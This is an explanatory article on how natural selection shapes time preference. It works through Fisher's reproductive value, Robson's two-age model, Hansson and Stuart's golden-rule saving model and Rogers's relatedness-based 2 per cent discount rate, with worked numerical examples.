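# How natural selection sets time preference

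## Time preference, fitness and why a growing population discounts

Time preference is the degree to which a person or an animal values a benefit less because it comes later. Economists usually take people's impatience as given and work out how much they will save or borrow. Evolutionary models instead treat impatience as an inherited trait, like clutch size, and predict how much of it natural selection would produce. The idea goes back to a short passage that R. A. Fisher, the statistician and geneticist, published in 1930. Economists and anthropologists began building explicit models around 1990.

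The models that Alger (2023) describes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* assume that individuals inherit preferences, which determine their choices and, through them, their evolutionary success. The individuals don't have to think about descendants. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, suppose that people have tastes for food, shelter and status, and that these tastes are common today because they once led to children. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use two options to illustrate why tastes would do better than counting children directly. Option A yields two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise; option B has the chances reversed. Someone who tries each once and keeps whichever did better (tossing a coin after a tie) ends up with B a third of the time, while someone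 with an inborn taste for A always chooses A.

### Discounting enjoyment and discounting fruit

If a woman is indifferent between 9 baskets of fruit now and 10 in a year, and every basket is worth the same to her, then her discount factor, the weight she gives to a benefit one period later, is 0.9. Her discount rate, the continuous yearly rate at which a later benefit loses value, is −ln 0.9, or about 10.5 per cent. A patient agent has a low discount rate. Her marginal rate of substitution, the amount of fruit next year that makes up for losing one small unit now, is 10/9, or about 1.11. If fruit left on the tree grows at a continuous rate of more than 10.5 per cent a year, she should wait. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that the same rule (wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate) appears in biology, economics and machine learning, though the fields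 disagree about where the discount rate comes from.

If every basket is worth the same, her discount rate on fruit equals her discount rate on enjoyment. The two can differ when extra baskets add less enjoyment. Suppose the enjoyment from c baskets is the square root of c, she will eat 1 basket this year and 4 next year, and she still gives next year's enjoyment a weight of 0.9. A little extra fruit this year adds enjoyment at a rate of 0.5 per basket. Next year, when she has more fruit, it adds only 0.25, which discounting cuts to 0.225. So she wants 0.5/0.225, or about 2.2, units of fruit next year for one small unit lost today. Her discount rate on fruit is therefore about 80 per cent a year, although her discount rate on enjoyment is still 10.5 per cent.

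In Tannira and Bettencourt's general relation, the discount rate on consumption equals the discount rate on utility plus the growth rate of consumption times a number for how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as consumption rises (here one half). Economists call the discount rate on utility the pure rate of time preference. The distinction between the two discount rates matters for evidence because an observer would most easily see the exchange rate between resources, as Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) point out in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*.

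### A birth as a loan

In the evolutionary models, offspring take the place of enjoyment. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013) reprints a passage in which Fisher treats the birth of a child as the loan of a life. If the child survives, its own children repay the loan over many years. Fisher asked what interest rate would make these repayments "the just equivalent of the loan". The answer is the population's growth rate.

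Demographers know the condition behind this as the Euler-Lotka equation:

∫ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a) da = 1, with the integral running over all ages a from birth onwards.

Here l(a) is the chance that a newborn survives to age a, and b(a) is the rate at which a survivor of that age has offspring. Their product is the repayment expected at age a. The term e^(−ra) shrinks that repayment to its present value at interest rate r. Only one value of r makes the present values add up to exactly one life, and a population that keeps these birth and death rates will settle into growing at that rate. (In a sexual species each parent gets credit for half a child, so that no birth counts twice.)

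Suppose a species reproduces without sex, every individual lives long enough to breed twice, and the average individual has 0.75 offspring at age one and 0.625 at age two. The growth factor L, which is next period's population divided by the current one, solves 1 = 0.75/L + 0.625/L², so L is 1.25. Discounted at the population's growth rate of 25 per cent per period, the offspring at age one are worth 0.6 of a life and those at age two 0.4, which add up to the one life that produced them. Without discounting they add up to 1.375, and this total must be greater than one for the population to grow.

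Fisher used the same arithmetic to value individuals of any age. Reproductive value is the contribution an individual of a given age and type makes to the distant future population. When all newborns are alike, it equals the present value of the offspring the individual can still expect, given that it has lived this long:

v(a) = [e^(ra) / l(a)] × ∫ e^(−rt) l(t) b(t) dt, with the integral running over ages t from a onwards.

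In the example, a newborn has a reproductive value of 1, a one-year-old about to breed has 0.75 + 0.625/1.25 = 1.25, and a two-year-old has 0.625. Fisher calculated reproductive value by age for Australian women of about 1911, whose birth and death rates implied population growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, and found that it peaked between the ages of 18 and 19. He estimated that without growth the peak would have come at about 16. Growth delays the peak because it lowers the value of a young girl's children, who are further in the future, relative to an older woman's. In *A theory of Fisher's reproductive value*, Grafen later gave the concept a rigorous general form that covers populations divided by sex or size as well as by age.

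Relatedness is the chance that a relative carries the same rare gene by descent. It is 1 for a clone and one half for a child. An evolutionary equilibrium is a state in which no rare mutation that changes the trait can spread. The one half still applies at an equilibrium where everybody carries the same gene and a child is certain to have it. The test of an equilibrium is whether a new mutant could invade, and a new mutant's mate almost certainly lacks the mutation, so the mutant's child has a one-half chance of carrying it. Robson and colleagues use the one half for this reason, and the anthropologist Alan Rogers built his 1994 theory of human impatience on it. The derivation that follows avoids this complication by leaving out sexual reproduction.

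### The two-age model

Robson and colleagues begin with a creature that always survives to age one, survives from then to age two with probability p, and dies after age two. It has a fixed stock of resources, I, and spends x on reproduction at age one, keeping I − x for age two. Spending x yields u(x) offspring, with diminishing returns. A gene determines x, and offspring inherit it unchanged.

Let y(t) be the number of one-year-olds at time t. Next period's one-year-olds are the offspring of parents who were aged one or two at the birth, so

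y(t+1) = u(x) y(t) + p u(I − x) y(t−1).

Whatever mix of ages the population starts with, it settles down to a constant growth factor L. Dividing through by y(t) and multiplying by L gives

L² = L u(x) + p u(I − x).

Each value of x has its own L. Fitness is the long-run growth rate of the lineage that carries a trait, and it equals ln L. Selection favours the x with the highest L simply because the lineage that carries it comes to outnumber the others. If two lineages start at the same size and one multiplies by 1.25 each period while the other multiplies by 1.20, the first will be about 59 times as large as the second after a hundred periods.

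To find the best x, differentiate both sides with respect to x:

2L L′ = L′ u(x) + L u′(x) − p u′(I − x).

At the maximum L′ is zero, which leaves u′(x) = (p/L) u′(I − x). This is also the condition for maximising

u(x) + (p/L) u(I − x)

with L held at its highest attainable value. So the members of the winning lineage behave as if they were maximising the discounted number of their expected offspring, with a discount factor of p/L. If δ is the continuous death rate, so that p = e^(−δ), and g is the growth rate, so that L = e^g, the discount rate is g + δ. It is population growth plus mortality.

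The formula describes the preferences of the creatures that remain after selection. It is not a short cut to finding the best strategy, because L has to be that strategy's growth factor. As Robson and Robalino remark about a version with three ages, one cannot know L before finding the strategy.

A worked case shows the size of the effect. Let u(x) be k times the square root of x, with I = 1 and p = 0.5. The condition for the best x becomes (1 − x)/x = (p/L)², so the share of resources used early is

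x = 1 / (1 + (p/L)²).

In a stationary population (L = 1, which requires k to be about 0.89), the early share is 0.80. In a richer environment where k is about 1.16, the best lineage grows by a quarter each period, p/L falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the early share rises to 0.86. The discount rate rises from 0.69 to 0.92 per period, and all of the increase comes from growth. The multiplier k affects the split only through L. A creature that kept to the 80 per cent split in the richer environment would have a growth factor of about 1.246 instead of 1.25. This small handicap would halve its lineage's size relative to the best lineage about every 230 periods.

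In the same case, the creature discounts late offspring steeply, at 0.92 per period, but it does not discount resources in the same way. At its chosen split, a small unit of resources is worth exactly as much to it at age two as at age one, because it has moved resources towards the early period until the two values were equal. An observer who offered it slightly more food later in return for slightly less now would find no impatience.

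Preferences can't be inferred from a single optimum, because many different criteria would pick out the same x. Robson and colleagues address this by letting circumstances vary between individuals, so that some have more resources and some get less for what they spend. Selection then has to produce the right choice in every situation. Among criteria that add separate terms for the two ages, only discounted offspring does this, up to changes of scale and added constants that don't affect choices. Its growth factor is the average for the whole lineage, and lucky and unlucky individuals should use the same one. This assumes idiosyncratic risk, which strikes individuals independently and averages out. Shocks that hit everyone together raise the discount rate further.

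The result keeps its form with more than two ages. In Robson and Robalino's model, the number of births at the next age needed to make up for one lost now is L divided by the chance of surviving to that age. The mortality part of the discount rate can therefore change with age, while the growth part stays the same. Economists have long assumed a constant discount rate, mainly for convenience, and part of that assumption follows from this model.

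The rate also applies to decisions that don't involve dividing food. Tannira and Bettencourt use it to work out when an animal should start to breed if waiting lets it grow larger and have more young per season. The animal should delay maturity as long as another year of waiting raises its fecundity by a larger percentage than the rates of population growth and juvenile mortality combined. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year and juvenile mortality is 3 per cent, it should wait until another year would add no more than about 5 per cent. In their calculation for a human-like life history, a proportional increase in fertility raises fitness most at about age 26.4, slightly before fecundity peaks at 27.2.

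### Shares of a growing population

Mortality adds to the discount rate because a creature that dies while waiting never has the later offspring. Population growth also adds to it, though the reason is less intuitive. Robson and colleagues explain it through compounding. An offspring today can herself have L offspring by tomorrow, so it takes L offspring tomorrow to equal one today.

In a population of 1,000 that grows by 25 per cent each period, a birth now adds a thousandth of the population to the parent's lineage. A birth next period adds one part in 1,250, which is 0.8 as much, so a lineage that gives up one birth now needs 1.25 births next period to make up the lost share. A parent that weights next period's births at 0.8 is discounting births at the growth rate, but it gives equal weight to equal shares of the population, whenever they arrive.

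Robson and Samuelson similarly describe a delayed birth as falling behind the rest of the population. Tannira and Bettencourt group population growth with inflation because in both cases the standard for valuing a unit changes during the wait. After allowing for the risk of death, a creature selected in a growing population may look impatient if we count its offspring but perfectly patient if we track its lineage's share of the population.

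When a population is shrinking, a later birth makes up a larger share of it than an earlier one. If the population shrinks by 10 per cent a period and a parent has a 0.95 chance of surviving the period, the parent's discount factor is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so a birth next period is worth more than a birth now. Fisher saw that his equation allowed negative rates, which he supposed were unknown in commerce.

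### When more death leaves the discount rate alone

Natural selection often does not favor less patience in a more dangerous world, because mortality is not independent of the other part of the formula.

Robson and Samuelson apply a single survival probability S to every age in every period, newborns included. Write b₁, b₂ and so on for births per living individual at each age, and Φ for L/S. The Euler-Lotka equation then becomes

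Φ = b₁ + b₂/Φ + b₃/Φ² + …

The discount rate is ln Φ, and S has dropped out of the equation that determines it. Births alone fix the rate. Take the earlier schedule of 0.75 offspring at age one and 0.625 at age two, and let death rise:

| Survival per period | Mortality rate | Growth rate | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.72 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.22 |

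Every death added to the second column is subtracted from the third. *Interaction Mortality*, a paper on the evolution of ageing, explains why intuitively. Selection favours a strategy when it propagates better than its rivals, and a hazard that strikes all of them equally gives none an advantage.

The offset is complete only if the extra mortality falls equally on all ages. In the two-age model, p applies only to the interval between the two breeding ages. Halving p from 0.5 to 0.25 in the stationary case, with k unchanged, raises the mortality rate by 0.69 but lowers growth by only 0.08, because one-year-olds already produced most of the offspring. The discount rate therefore nearly doubles, from 0.69 to 1.31, and the share of resources used early rises from 0.80 to 0.93.

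A change in mortality at young ages can have the opposite effect. Lenart, Psalmon and Towbin (2025), in *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging*, simulated populations of 10,000 in which the rate of ageing could mutate, and cut mortality by 20 per cent from a chosen age onwards. Faster ageing evolved than without the cut when it began early in life, and slower ageing evolved when it began late, with the switch usually at around the age of first reproduction. They attribute this to population growth. Protecting the young raises a population's capacity to grow more than protecting the old does, which makes late reproduction count for less and so can select for creatures that invest less in their own future.

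No real population grows forever, and the effect of mortality on the discount rate depends on how growth stops. If crowding lowers survival equally at all ages, Robson and Samuelson's result holds. In the table, survival would settle at 0.80, and a new predator would only take animals that crowding would have killed. If crowding lowers births instead, long-run growth is zero with or without the extra deaths, so no lasting fall in growth offsets them, and the discount rate rises with mortality. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* supports this for several traits. In that model, outside mortality changed growth rate, age and size at maturity, and investment in bodily repair, except where crowding affected survival equally at all ages.

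For humans, the growth term is close to zero over the long run. Robson and colleagues take our evolutionary history to span 1.8 million years. Even at 0.01 per cent growth a year, a population would have multiplied by about 10⁷⁸ in that time. So the basic theory predicts a discount rate about equal to mortality. Robson and colleagues put hunter-gatherer mortality at 1 per cent a year for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds. Robson and Samuelson, however, cite estimated discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent for modern subjects.

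## Hansson and Stuart, 1990: selection of saving behaviour

The two-age model describes how a creature spreads resources over its own life. People also leave things to their children, such as cleared fields, herds and tools, and so consume less themselves to let the next generation consume more. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990) concluded that natural selection would produce the golden rule level of this saving, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption per person.

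### Competing clans

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes Hansson and Stuart's model as a competition between clans that may differ in how much they save, with a ceiling on the total population. Lo and Zhang (2018) note in *Biological Economics* that the full model also covers the choice between consumption and leisure. The saving result doesn't depend on leisure, and a simpler version shows how it arises.

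In the model, each person lives for one period. She receives capital k from her parent and uses it to produce f(k), with diminishing returns. She consumes c and divides the rest equally among her n children, so each child starts with (f(k) − c)/n. The children inherit her attitude to saving unchanged. The more she consumes, the more children she has, and at one level of consumption she has exactly one child, which keeps her clan at a constant size. Land is limited, so output per person falls as the total population rises.

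Any clan whose members consume more than this replacement level grows. Its growth crowds the land and lowers everybody's output, until some clans fall below the replacement level and shrink. In the end, the only clan left is the one that needs the least land per person to consume at the replacement level, which is also the one that can sustain the highest consumption on a given amount of land.

If capital wears out within a generation and the population is stationary, each parent has to replace all the capital she started with, so her consumption is c = f(k) − k. Consumption is highest at f′(k) = 1, where one more unit of capital adds just the one unit of output needed to replace it.

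This illustrative example doesn't come from the 1990 paper. Suppose capital k produces output f(k) = k^(1/3). A clan that saves a share s of its output settles at capital of s^(3/2), output of s^(1/2) and consumption of (1 − s)s^(1/2). If its members weight the next generation's welfare by w relative to their own, they add capital until w f′(k) = 1, so s = w/3.

| Weight on next generation | Share of output saved | Capital per person | Output per person | Consumption per person | Population the land could support |
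|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.068 | 0.408 | 0.340 | 78% of maximum |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.385 | maximum |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.544 | 0.816 | 0.272 | 50% of maximum |

The last column gives the population each clan could sustain if it had the country to itself, assuming output per person is the cube root of capital per person times land per person. It illustrates another of Hansson and Stuart's conclusions, that selection leads to the largest population the environment can sustain.

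The clan that saves two thirds has the most capital and the most output, but it consumes the least, because replacing its capital takes two thirds of its output. If its members cut their saving to one third, every generation would gain, including the one that made the cut, whose consumption would double to 0.544. Only people who cared twice as much about the next generation as about their own would refuse. Under selection, a clan can therefore die out from saving too much for its heirs as well as from saving too little.

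How fast this happens depends on how strongly consumption affects fertility. Suppose the number of children is proportional to consumption. Once the clan that saves a third has filled the country, a clan that saves a sixth shrinks by about 8 per cent a generation, and one that saves two thirds shrinks by about 21 per cent. (A shrinking clan has fewer heirs, who each get more capital, and these figures allow for that.)

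Thrift reduces the number of offspring at first. In a country where people save a sixth, a mutant who saves a third consumes a fifth less than her neighbours and has 0.8 children for each one of theirs. But each of her children starts with 2.5 times as much capital as a neighbour's child, and from then on her lineage grows by nearly 9 per cent a generation. It overtakes the average neighbour's lineage in the fourth generation.

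In a full country, the long-run growth rate cannot be used to compare the fitness of surviving clans, because it is zero for all of them. Robson suggests that where resources limit numbers, a type's long-run population might be a better measure of fitness. The growth rate still works for a clan while it is rare, as with the thrifty mutant.

*Impatience to Consume and Population Growth in a Simple Agrarian Economy*, by Amundsen and Skonhoft, also links patience to population size, using a model in which a farming community divides its labour between growing food and clearing land. Patient communities clear more land and end up with more people, and in the paper's worked case population is highest when the discount rate is zero. In the long run, consumption per person returns to the same subsistence level whatever the discount rate, so members of patient communities are no better fed. The model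 has no competing lineages, so it supports the claim about population size but does not show that selection would favour patience.

### Zero discounting and population growth

Hansson and Stuart describe the selected people as acting as if they maximized the sum of welfare per person over all present and future generations, without discounting. Suppose one generation of the clan that saves a sixth gives up 0.124 of consumption to raise its heirs' capital to the golden-rule level. Every later generation, if it maintains that capital, consumes 0.045 more than before. The total gains exceed the cost after three generations and keep growing, so people who count all generations equally will make the sacrifice. People who halve the weight with each generation will refuse, because they value all the future gains together at only 0.045.

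An undiscounted sum over endless generations is infinite, so "as large as possible" has to mean that no other plan's running total eventually exceeds this plan's and stays above it. To follow such a plan, a parent only needs to care enough about providing for her own children to save a third of her output.

This is consistent with Fisher's loan of a life, where the interest rate equals population growth, because this result concerns welfare per person and Fisher's concerns goods. Suppose a clan of 100 people will have 125 members in the next generation. If each of the 100 gives up a basket of fruit, the 100 baskets must grow to 125 for each member of the next generation to have an extra basket. The 100 therefore require a return of 25 per cent even though they give a descendant's welfare the same weight as their own.

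With a growth factor of L, steady consumption is f(k) − Lk, which is highest where f′(k) = L. Savers then discount goods at ln L, the growth rate, but do not discount welfare per person. (They discount each generation's total welfare at the growth rate, because they give a large generation no more weight than a small one.) Robson calls this result the unmodified golden rule. In the modified version, savers also discount welfare per person, so the return on capital has to cover both that discounting and growth.

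Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate of between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that the upper figure depends on selection being able to change time preference within a few centuries, which later studies have examined using models calibrated to historical data. The upper figure would also mean that people have become less patient as population growth has sped up.

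Zero discounting of welfare doesn't require a full environment. Robson describes a model he built with Myrna Wooders in which labour and capital each come in several types. A society growing at the highest balanced rate must pay each type according to what one more unit of it adds to output, which again implies a zero rate of time preference.

### Samuelson's biological interest rate

Economists already knew of an interest rate equal to population growth from a paper that Paul Samuelson published in 1958. Lee (2019), in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*, gives a general derivation. Nobody in this economy can store goods or build anything. Over a lifetime, the present value of what a person expects to earn has to equal the present value of what she expects to consume:

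∫ e^(−rx) p(x) [y(x) − c(x)] dx = 0

Here r is the interest rate, p(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, and y(x) and c(x) are earnings and consumption at that age. The economy as a whole has to consume exactly what it produces in each period. If the population grows at rate n, people aged x come from a smaller generation of births, so their numbers carry a weight of e^(−nx):

∫ e^(−nx) p(x) [y(x) − c(x)] dx = 0

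The two conditions are identical when r = n. This rate, the biological interest rate, also allows the best lifetime consumption possible in a steady economy.

Private lending generally fails to produce the best pattern of consumption over a lifetime. In Samuelson's example, people earn the same amount in each of two working periods and nothing in a third, when they are retired. With a stationary population and logarithmic utility, the best plan is to consume two thirds of a period's earnings in each period. But workers can save for retirement only by lending to younger workers, who have little reason to borrow until the interest rate falls to about −70 per cent per period. At that rate, people consume about 1.43 times a period's earnings when young, 0.43 in middle age and 0.13 in retirement. Samuelson's remedy was a social contract under which workers support the retired and can count on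 the same support later.

Samuelson's argument shows that this interest rate would be good for people, but it doesn't explain why they would reach it without such a contract. Selection among clans is one explanation. In the same essay, Samuelson remarked that altruistic cultures "may have great survival and expansion powers", though he was referring to custom and law as well as motives.

In Hansson and Stuart's model, however, parents pass capital to their children, whereas Samuelson's depends on goods passing from workers to the old. Lee finds that income flows from older to younger people in hunter-gatherer societies and in most low- and middle-income countries, and that the direction has reversed in about half a dozen rich ones. Bequests to children therefore fit the conditions of most human evolution better than pensions do.

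### Inheritance, property and fertility

Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, points out that Hansson and Stuart leave out sexual reproduction and consider only choices between generations. With sexual reproduction, a parent's relatedness to a child is one half. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, explain that a parent can't tell which children inherited her gene for thrift, so she has to give equally to all of them. Other things being equal, this doubles the return that saving must earn, and Rogers derived a discount rate of about 2 per cent a year from this factor of two. Zero discounting of welfare therefore depends heavily on clonal inheritance.

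The model also assumes that children receive what their parents saved. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, objects that theft and violence may have prevented this. Suppose, in the illustration, that thieves take half of all capital before the heirs can use it, and that the loot is spread evenly over the whole population. A parent who saves one more unit then leaves only half of it to her own children, so she stops saving once the return falls below 2. Every clan saves a sixth and consumes 0.340, exactly as if its members cared half as much about the next generation.

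If raiders burn what they take, the required return on capital that survives is again 2. But parents have to set aside two units for every one that survives, and the share of output they save stays at a third. Insecurity lowers the saving rate in this example only when other people's children benefit from the stolen goods. The saving rate would also fall if a clan held its capital in common, since someone who saved less could eat more while her children still drew on the common stock.

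Hansson and Stuart argued that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for work and saving, with few people and much capital per head. They suggested that this might be why regions with harsh winters were the first to escape Malthusian conditions. Collins thinks the risk of having savings stolen could explain differences in thrift between peoples equally well. In the simple version of the model, poorer land leaves the best saving rate at one third, so the argument about winters depends on another factor, such as the larger benefit of extra consumption in a harsh climate and its effect on how much people work. The argument also has to account for the dense populations that now live in many of these regions. Collins suggests that preferences might have formed when people first settled there and changed little since.

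The assumption that consumption turns into offspring is the hardest to defend for modern people. *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, by Collins, Baer and Weber, notes that Hansson and Stuart don't say how people divide resources between consuming and reproducing. It offers two defences of the assumption, that consumption could include what parents spend on their children and that it could attract mates. For the second, it cites a model by De Fraja in which females prefer males who consume conspicuously, so a male who maximises his consumption also maximises his fitness.

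Neither defence applies where people consume at the expense of having children. The biologist Alan Grafen raised this problem about a model by Robert Barro and Gary Becker in which people value both consumption and the number of their children. He asked what evolutionary purpose consumption served if it left fewer resources for offspring. One reply is that small, well-provided families could leave more descendants in the long run, but the evidence in Collins and colleagues' review goes against this. Kaplan and colleagues found in 1995 that men were not maximising their number of grandchildren, and other studies of developed countries found that people from larger families tend to have more children themselves.

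Selection for the golden rule weakens if fertility stops rising with consumption, and it reverses if richer people have fewer children. Hansson and Stuart's model is therefore better suited to explaining preferences people inherited from poorer times than to predicting how preferences are changing in rich countries today.

### Do people save as much as the golden rule requires?

With a production function like the one in the illustration, the golden-rule saving rate equals capital's share of income, here one third. Collins reports that developed Western countries save well below that rate, while Asian countries come closer to it and by some accounts exceed it. Interest rates also suggest that people discount more than the theory allows. In the passage that Collins reprints, Fisher had already noted that even thinly settled dominions grew more slowly than money earning interest. Evidence on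 communities without modern markets is scattered, but Amundsen and Skonhoft cite studies that found high discount rates among rural households in India, Indonesia, Zambia and Ethiopia.

Small shortfalls in saving are easy to explain, because consumption changes little near its peak. In the illustration, a clan that saves 30 per cent of its output consumes 0.383 instead of 0.385, and its size relative to the golden-rule clan would halve in about 270 generations. For a clan that saves 25 per cent, this would take about 40 generations. People had little durable wealth to leave for most of human history, so selection may not have had time to remove errors of this size. Larger shortfalls need another explanation, since the relative size of a clan that saves a sixth of its output would halve in eight or nine generations.

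Kinship and theft could each account for saving as low as a sixth. Collins, drawing on Robson and Samuelson's work, also replies in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that risks that strike a whole population at once could partly explain why people show higher rates of time preference than the couple of per cent a year that most evolutionary models predict. None of these replies would explain a country that saves more than the golden rule requires, because they all predict less saving.

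## Rogers, 1994: relatedness to offspring and a 2 per cent discount rate

In 1994 Rogers added sexual reproduction and saving for one's own later years, both of which Hansson and Stuart had left out. He concluded that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should average about 2 per cent a year, and that young adults should discount the future faster than older adults.

### Three exchange rates between now and later

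Rogers took his method from Hansson and Stuart. He compares three marginal rates of substitution between present and future benefits: the one that keeps a woman's fitness unchanged, the one that leaves her equally satisfied, and the one at which she can lend in the market.

Selection favours preferences that match fitness. Suppose giving up a basket of fruit this year lowers a woman's fitness by exactly as much as gaining 1.02 baskets next year would raise it. If she required 1.10 baskets, she would turn down an offer of 1.05 that would have raised her fitness, so a mutation that made her slightly more patient would spread. If she accepted 1.01, the trade would lower her fitness, so a mutation that made her less patient would spread. If she required exactly 1.02, no mutation that changed her patience could raise her fitness.

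Trade brings preferences into line with the interest rate. Someone who can lend at an interest rate above her own discount rate keeps lending until she has so little now, and expects so much later, that another loan would leave her no better off. Once selection and trade have both reached equilibrium, the three rates are equal. Rogers could therefore predict an interest rate from birth rates, death rates and kinship.

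Selection could have set people's time preferences long before anyone lent at interest, and modern people would then apply those preferences when they borrow and save. Rogers considered the objection that people learn how patient to be from those around them. He replied that selection also shaped the capacity for culture, so people will tend to learn what selection would have favoured. He accepted that culture makes the predictions less reliable but thought the effect might be small.

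### Trading one person's survival for another's

Rogers measures costs and benefits as small changes in the chance of survival. Suppose a gene leads a woman aged x to take a small extra risk of dying, C, which τ years later raises the chance of survival of someone then aged z by B. Rogers calls the woman the donor and the person who benefits the recipient, although they can be the same person at two ages.

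The cost is C v(x), where v(x) is the donor's reproductive value, because her death would lose all the births she can still expect. The benefit is B v(z), with two reductions. The recipient carries the gene only with probability R, the relatedness between the two (1 if the donor is her own recipient). And population growth at rate g multiplies the weight of births τ years later by e^(−gτ), as in Fisher's loan of a life. The gene neither spreads nor declines when

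C v(x) = B R e^(−gτ) v(z),

so the marginal rate of substitution in fitness is

B/C = v(x) / [R e^(−gτ) v(z)].

The donor's chance of living to age x multiplies both sides and cancels out. The calculation holds for a gene that is very rare or nearly universal. Rogers notes that there is no theory for a gene of intermediate frequency.

In a sexually reproducing version of the two-age population with 80 per cent survival and no growth, a one-year-old about to breed has a reproductive value of 1.25, and a two-year-old has 0.625. If a one-year-old takes a risk now to be safer herself at age two, she needs 1.25/0.625, or 2, units of survival later for each unit now. If she takes it for a newborn daughter, who will be one year old next period and is related to her by 0.5, she needs 1.25/(0.5 × 1.25), which is also 2. So a mother should be indifferent between keeping the benefit and passing it on.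 If daughters were clones, one unit would be enough, and she should always pass it on.

These figures hold only if the recipient is certain to be alive when the benefit arrives. If the chance of that is 0.8, the mother should ask for 2.5 units instead of 2. Robson and Szentes list the neglect of mortality among the lesser faults of Rogers's analysis. The criticism applies to this formula, but Rogers's second model includes the chance that the donor or her children die first.

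If people trade food instead of survival, the answer also depends on how much an extra basket helps a person survive at each age. A woman who expects to be richer later will want more than the formula's return, because extra baskets will add less to her survival then. Rogers finds three reasons for impatience: people may expect their consumption to rise, their reproductive value falls through adult life, and the benefit may go to a descendant instead of themselves.

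The second reason can also work in reverse. A woman of fifty can have no more children, and her reproductive value is low. Her daughter's is much higher, even after halving for relatedness, so the mother should be willing to give up a basket now even if her daughter gets less than one basket later.

Economic models usually assume that the pleasure of a given meal doesn't depend on the eater's age. Rogers concludes that this assumption is wrong if preferences are at an evolutionary equilibrium. He suggests instead that the value a person puts on an extra basket is proportional to her reproductive value multiplied by the basket's effect on her survival. If her preferences vary with age in this way and the population's size is constant, she needs no further discount on her own future.

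A benefit to a child counts half as much as the same benefit to the parent, however long the delay. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 6.9 per cent a year if the delay is ten years, and 2.3 per cent if it is thirty. Rogers's theory fixes the weights at one half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on, whereas Barro and Becker's earlier model let parents give their descendants any weight.

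### From mother to daughter

Rogers gets his interest rate from a particular kind of gift. A mother gives something up at a certain age, say 25, so that her daughter can have more when she is 25 herself. The two women have the same reproductive value at that age, so v(x) and v(z) cancel. If living standards are steady, they also consume the same amount, and an extra basket does as much for one as for the other. Only relatedness and population growth are left. With R equal to one half and a delay of one generation, T, the required return is 2e^(gT). Setting this equal to the market return, e^(iT), gives

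i = (ln 2)/T + g.

T is the average age of mothers at the birth of their daughters, which was 28.9 years in Taiwan in 1906. With no population growth, the interest rate is 0.693/28.9, or 2.4 per cent a year, which doubles a loan in 28.9 years. The choice of population makes little difference. In nineteenth-century Utah, T was about 28 years for women and 30 for men, which gives rates of 2.5 and 2.3 per cent.

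The discount rate is the same for a gift that skips a generation. A grandmother's relatedness to her granddaughter is one quarter, so her gift must grow fourfold to offset this, but it has two generations of length T in which to grow, and (ln 4)/2T equals (ln 2)/T.

Rogers also describes how a population might reach this rate. While investment in the next generation yields more than the required return, larger families produce enough to support themselves, and the population grows. Growth makes each further investment less productive. The process stops when the return falls to 2 per generation. From then on, each daughter lives as well at 25 as her mother did at that age, as the derivation assumed.

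If parents and children are clones, R is 1, its logarithm is zero and the first term disappears. The interest rate then equals population growth, as Hansson and Stuart had found. (The same would hold for software that copies itself exactly.) Without population growth, all of Rogers's 2.4 per cent therefore comes from sexual reproduction.

Of the two terms, only population growth can change sharply within a decade. Relatedness is fixed, and generation length can't change much unless the biology of maturing or ageing evolves. But Rogers argues that interest rates should not track population growth from year to year. In his theory, growth affects interest only by changing which preferences evolve, which takes a very long time. The relevant growth rate is the average over a long evolutionary past, which was close to zero. Interest should therefore stay near 2 per cent whatever the current rate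 of population growth.

Rogers judged that his prediction agreed reasonably well with observation, but a match this loose is weak support. Gordon Getty had argued on different grounds that the interest rate should be 1/T, which comes to 3.5 per cent, and Rogers himself thought the similarity between the two results was probably a coincidence. The theory fits less well with the discount rates people reveal in their choices, which Collins says are typically more than 10 per cent a year.

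The derivation assumes that mothers want to make some gift of this kind, a weakness that Rogers partly acknowledged. Robson and Szentes later showed that the best such gift can be zero, in which case the formula doesn't determine the interest rate.

### When the recipient is unknown

Rogers's second model accounts for uncertainty about who will be alive to receive a future benefit. A woman who plants an orchard, for example, may live to eat the fruit herself, or she may die first and leave three children, or none. The model gives the benefit to one person, either the donor or a living descendant, depending on whose use of it would add most to the donor's fitness. The value of a future benefit is then an average over all the families she might have by that date, with a value of zero where nobody is left to receive it.

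To calculate the average, Rogers treated births as random events whose frequency depends on the parent's age, and assumed that each child lived or died independently. He ranked the possible recipients by relatedness times reproductive value, then worked out each one's chance of being the highest-ranked person alive. He followed families for five generations, enough to cover the century after a donor's birth.

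The calculation requires prehistoric birth and death rates, which nobody has, so Rogers took birth rates from natural-fertility populations. People in these populations may space their births, but they don't stop at a chosen family size. Total fertility varies widely between them, but fertility rises and falls with a woman's age in much the same way in all of them. For women, he used data from Taiwan, Libya and Utah, along with a standard fertility schedule for such populations. For men, he could find only three sets of data, from Utah, Libya and the Turkmen of Persia. Men's fertility peaked in the mid-twenties in Utah and at least ten years later in the other two. For deaths, he used a model life table with a life expectancy of about 45 years, and he scaled fertility so that the population neither grew nor shrank.

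The results for a 20-year-old woman, based on the Utah data, show how unevenly the discounting falls:

| Age when the benefit arrives | Discount rate over the previous five years | Value at age 20 of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.9% a year | 0.74 |
| 30 | 5.0% a year | 0.58 |
| 35 | 1.2% a year | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.7% a year | 0.53 |
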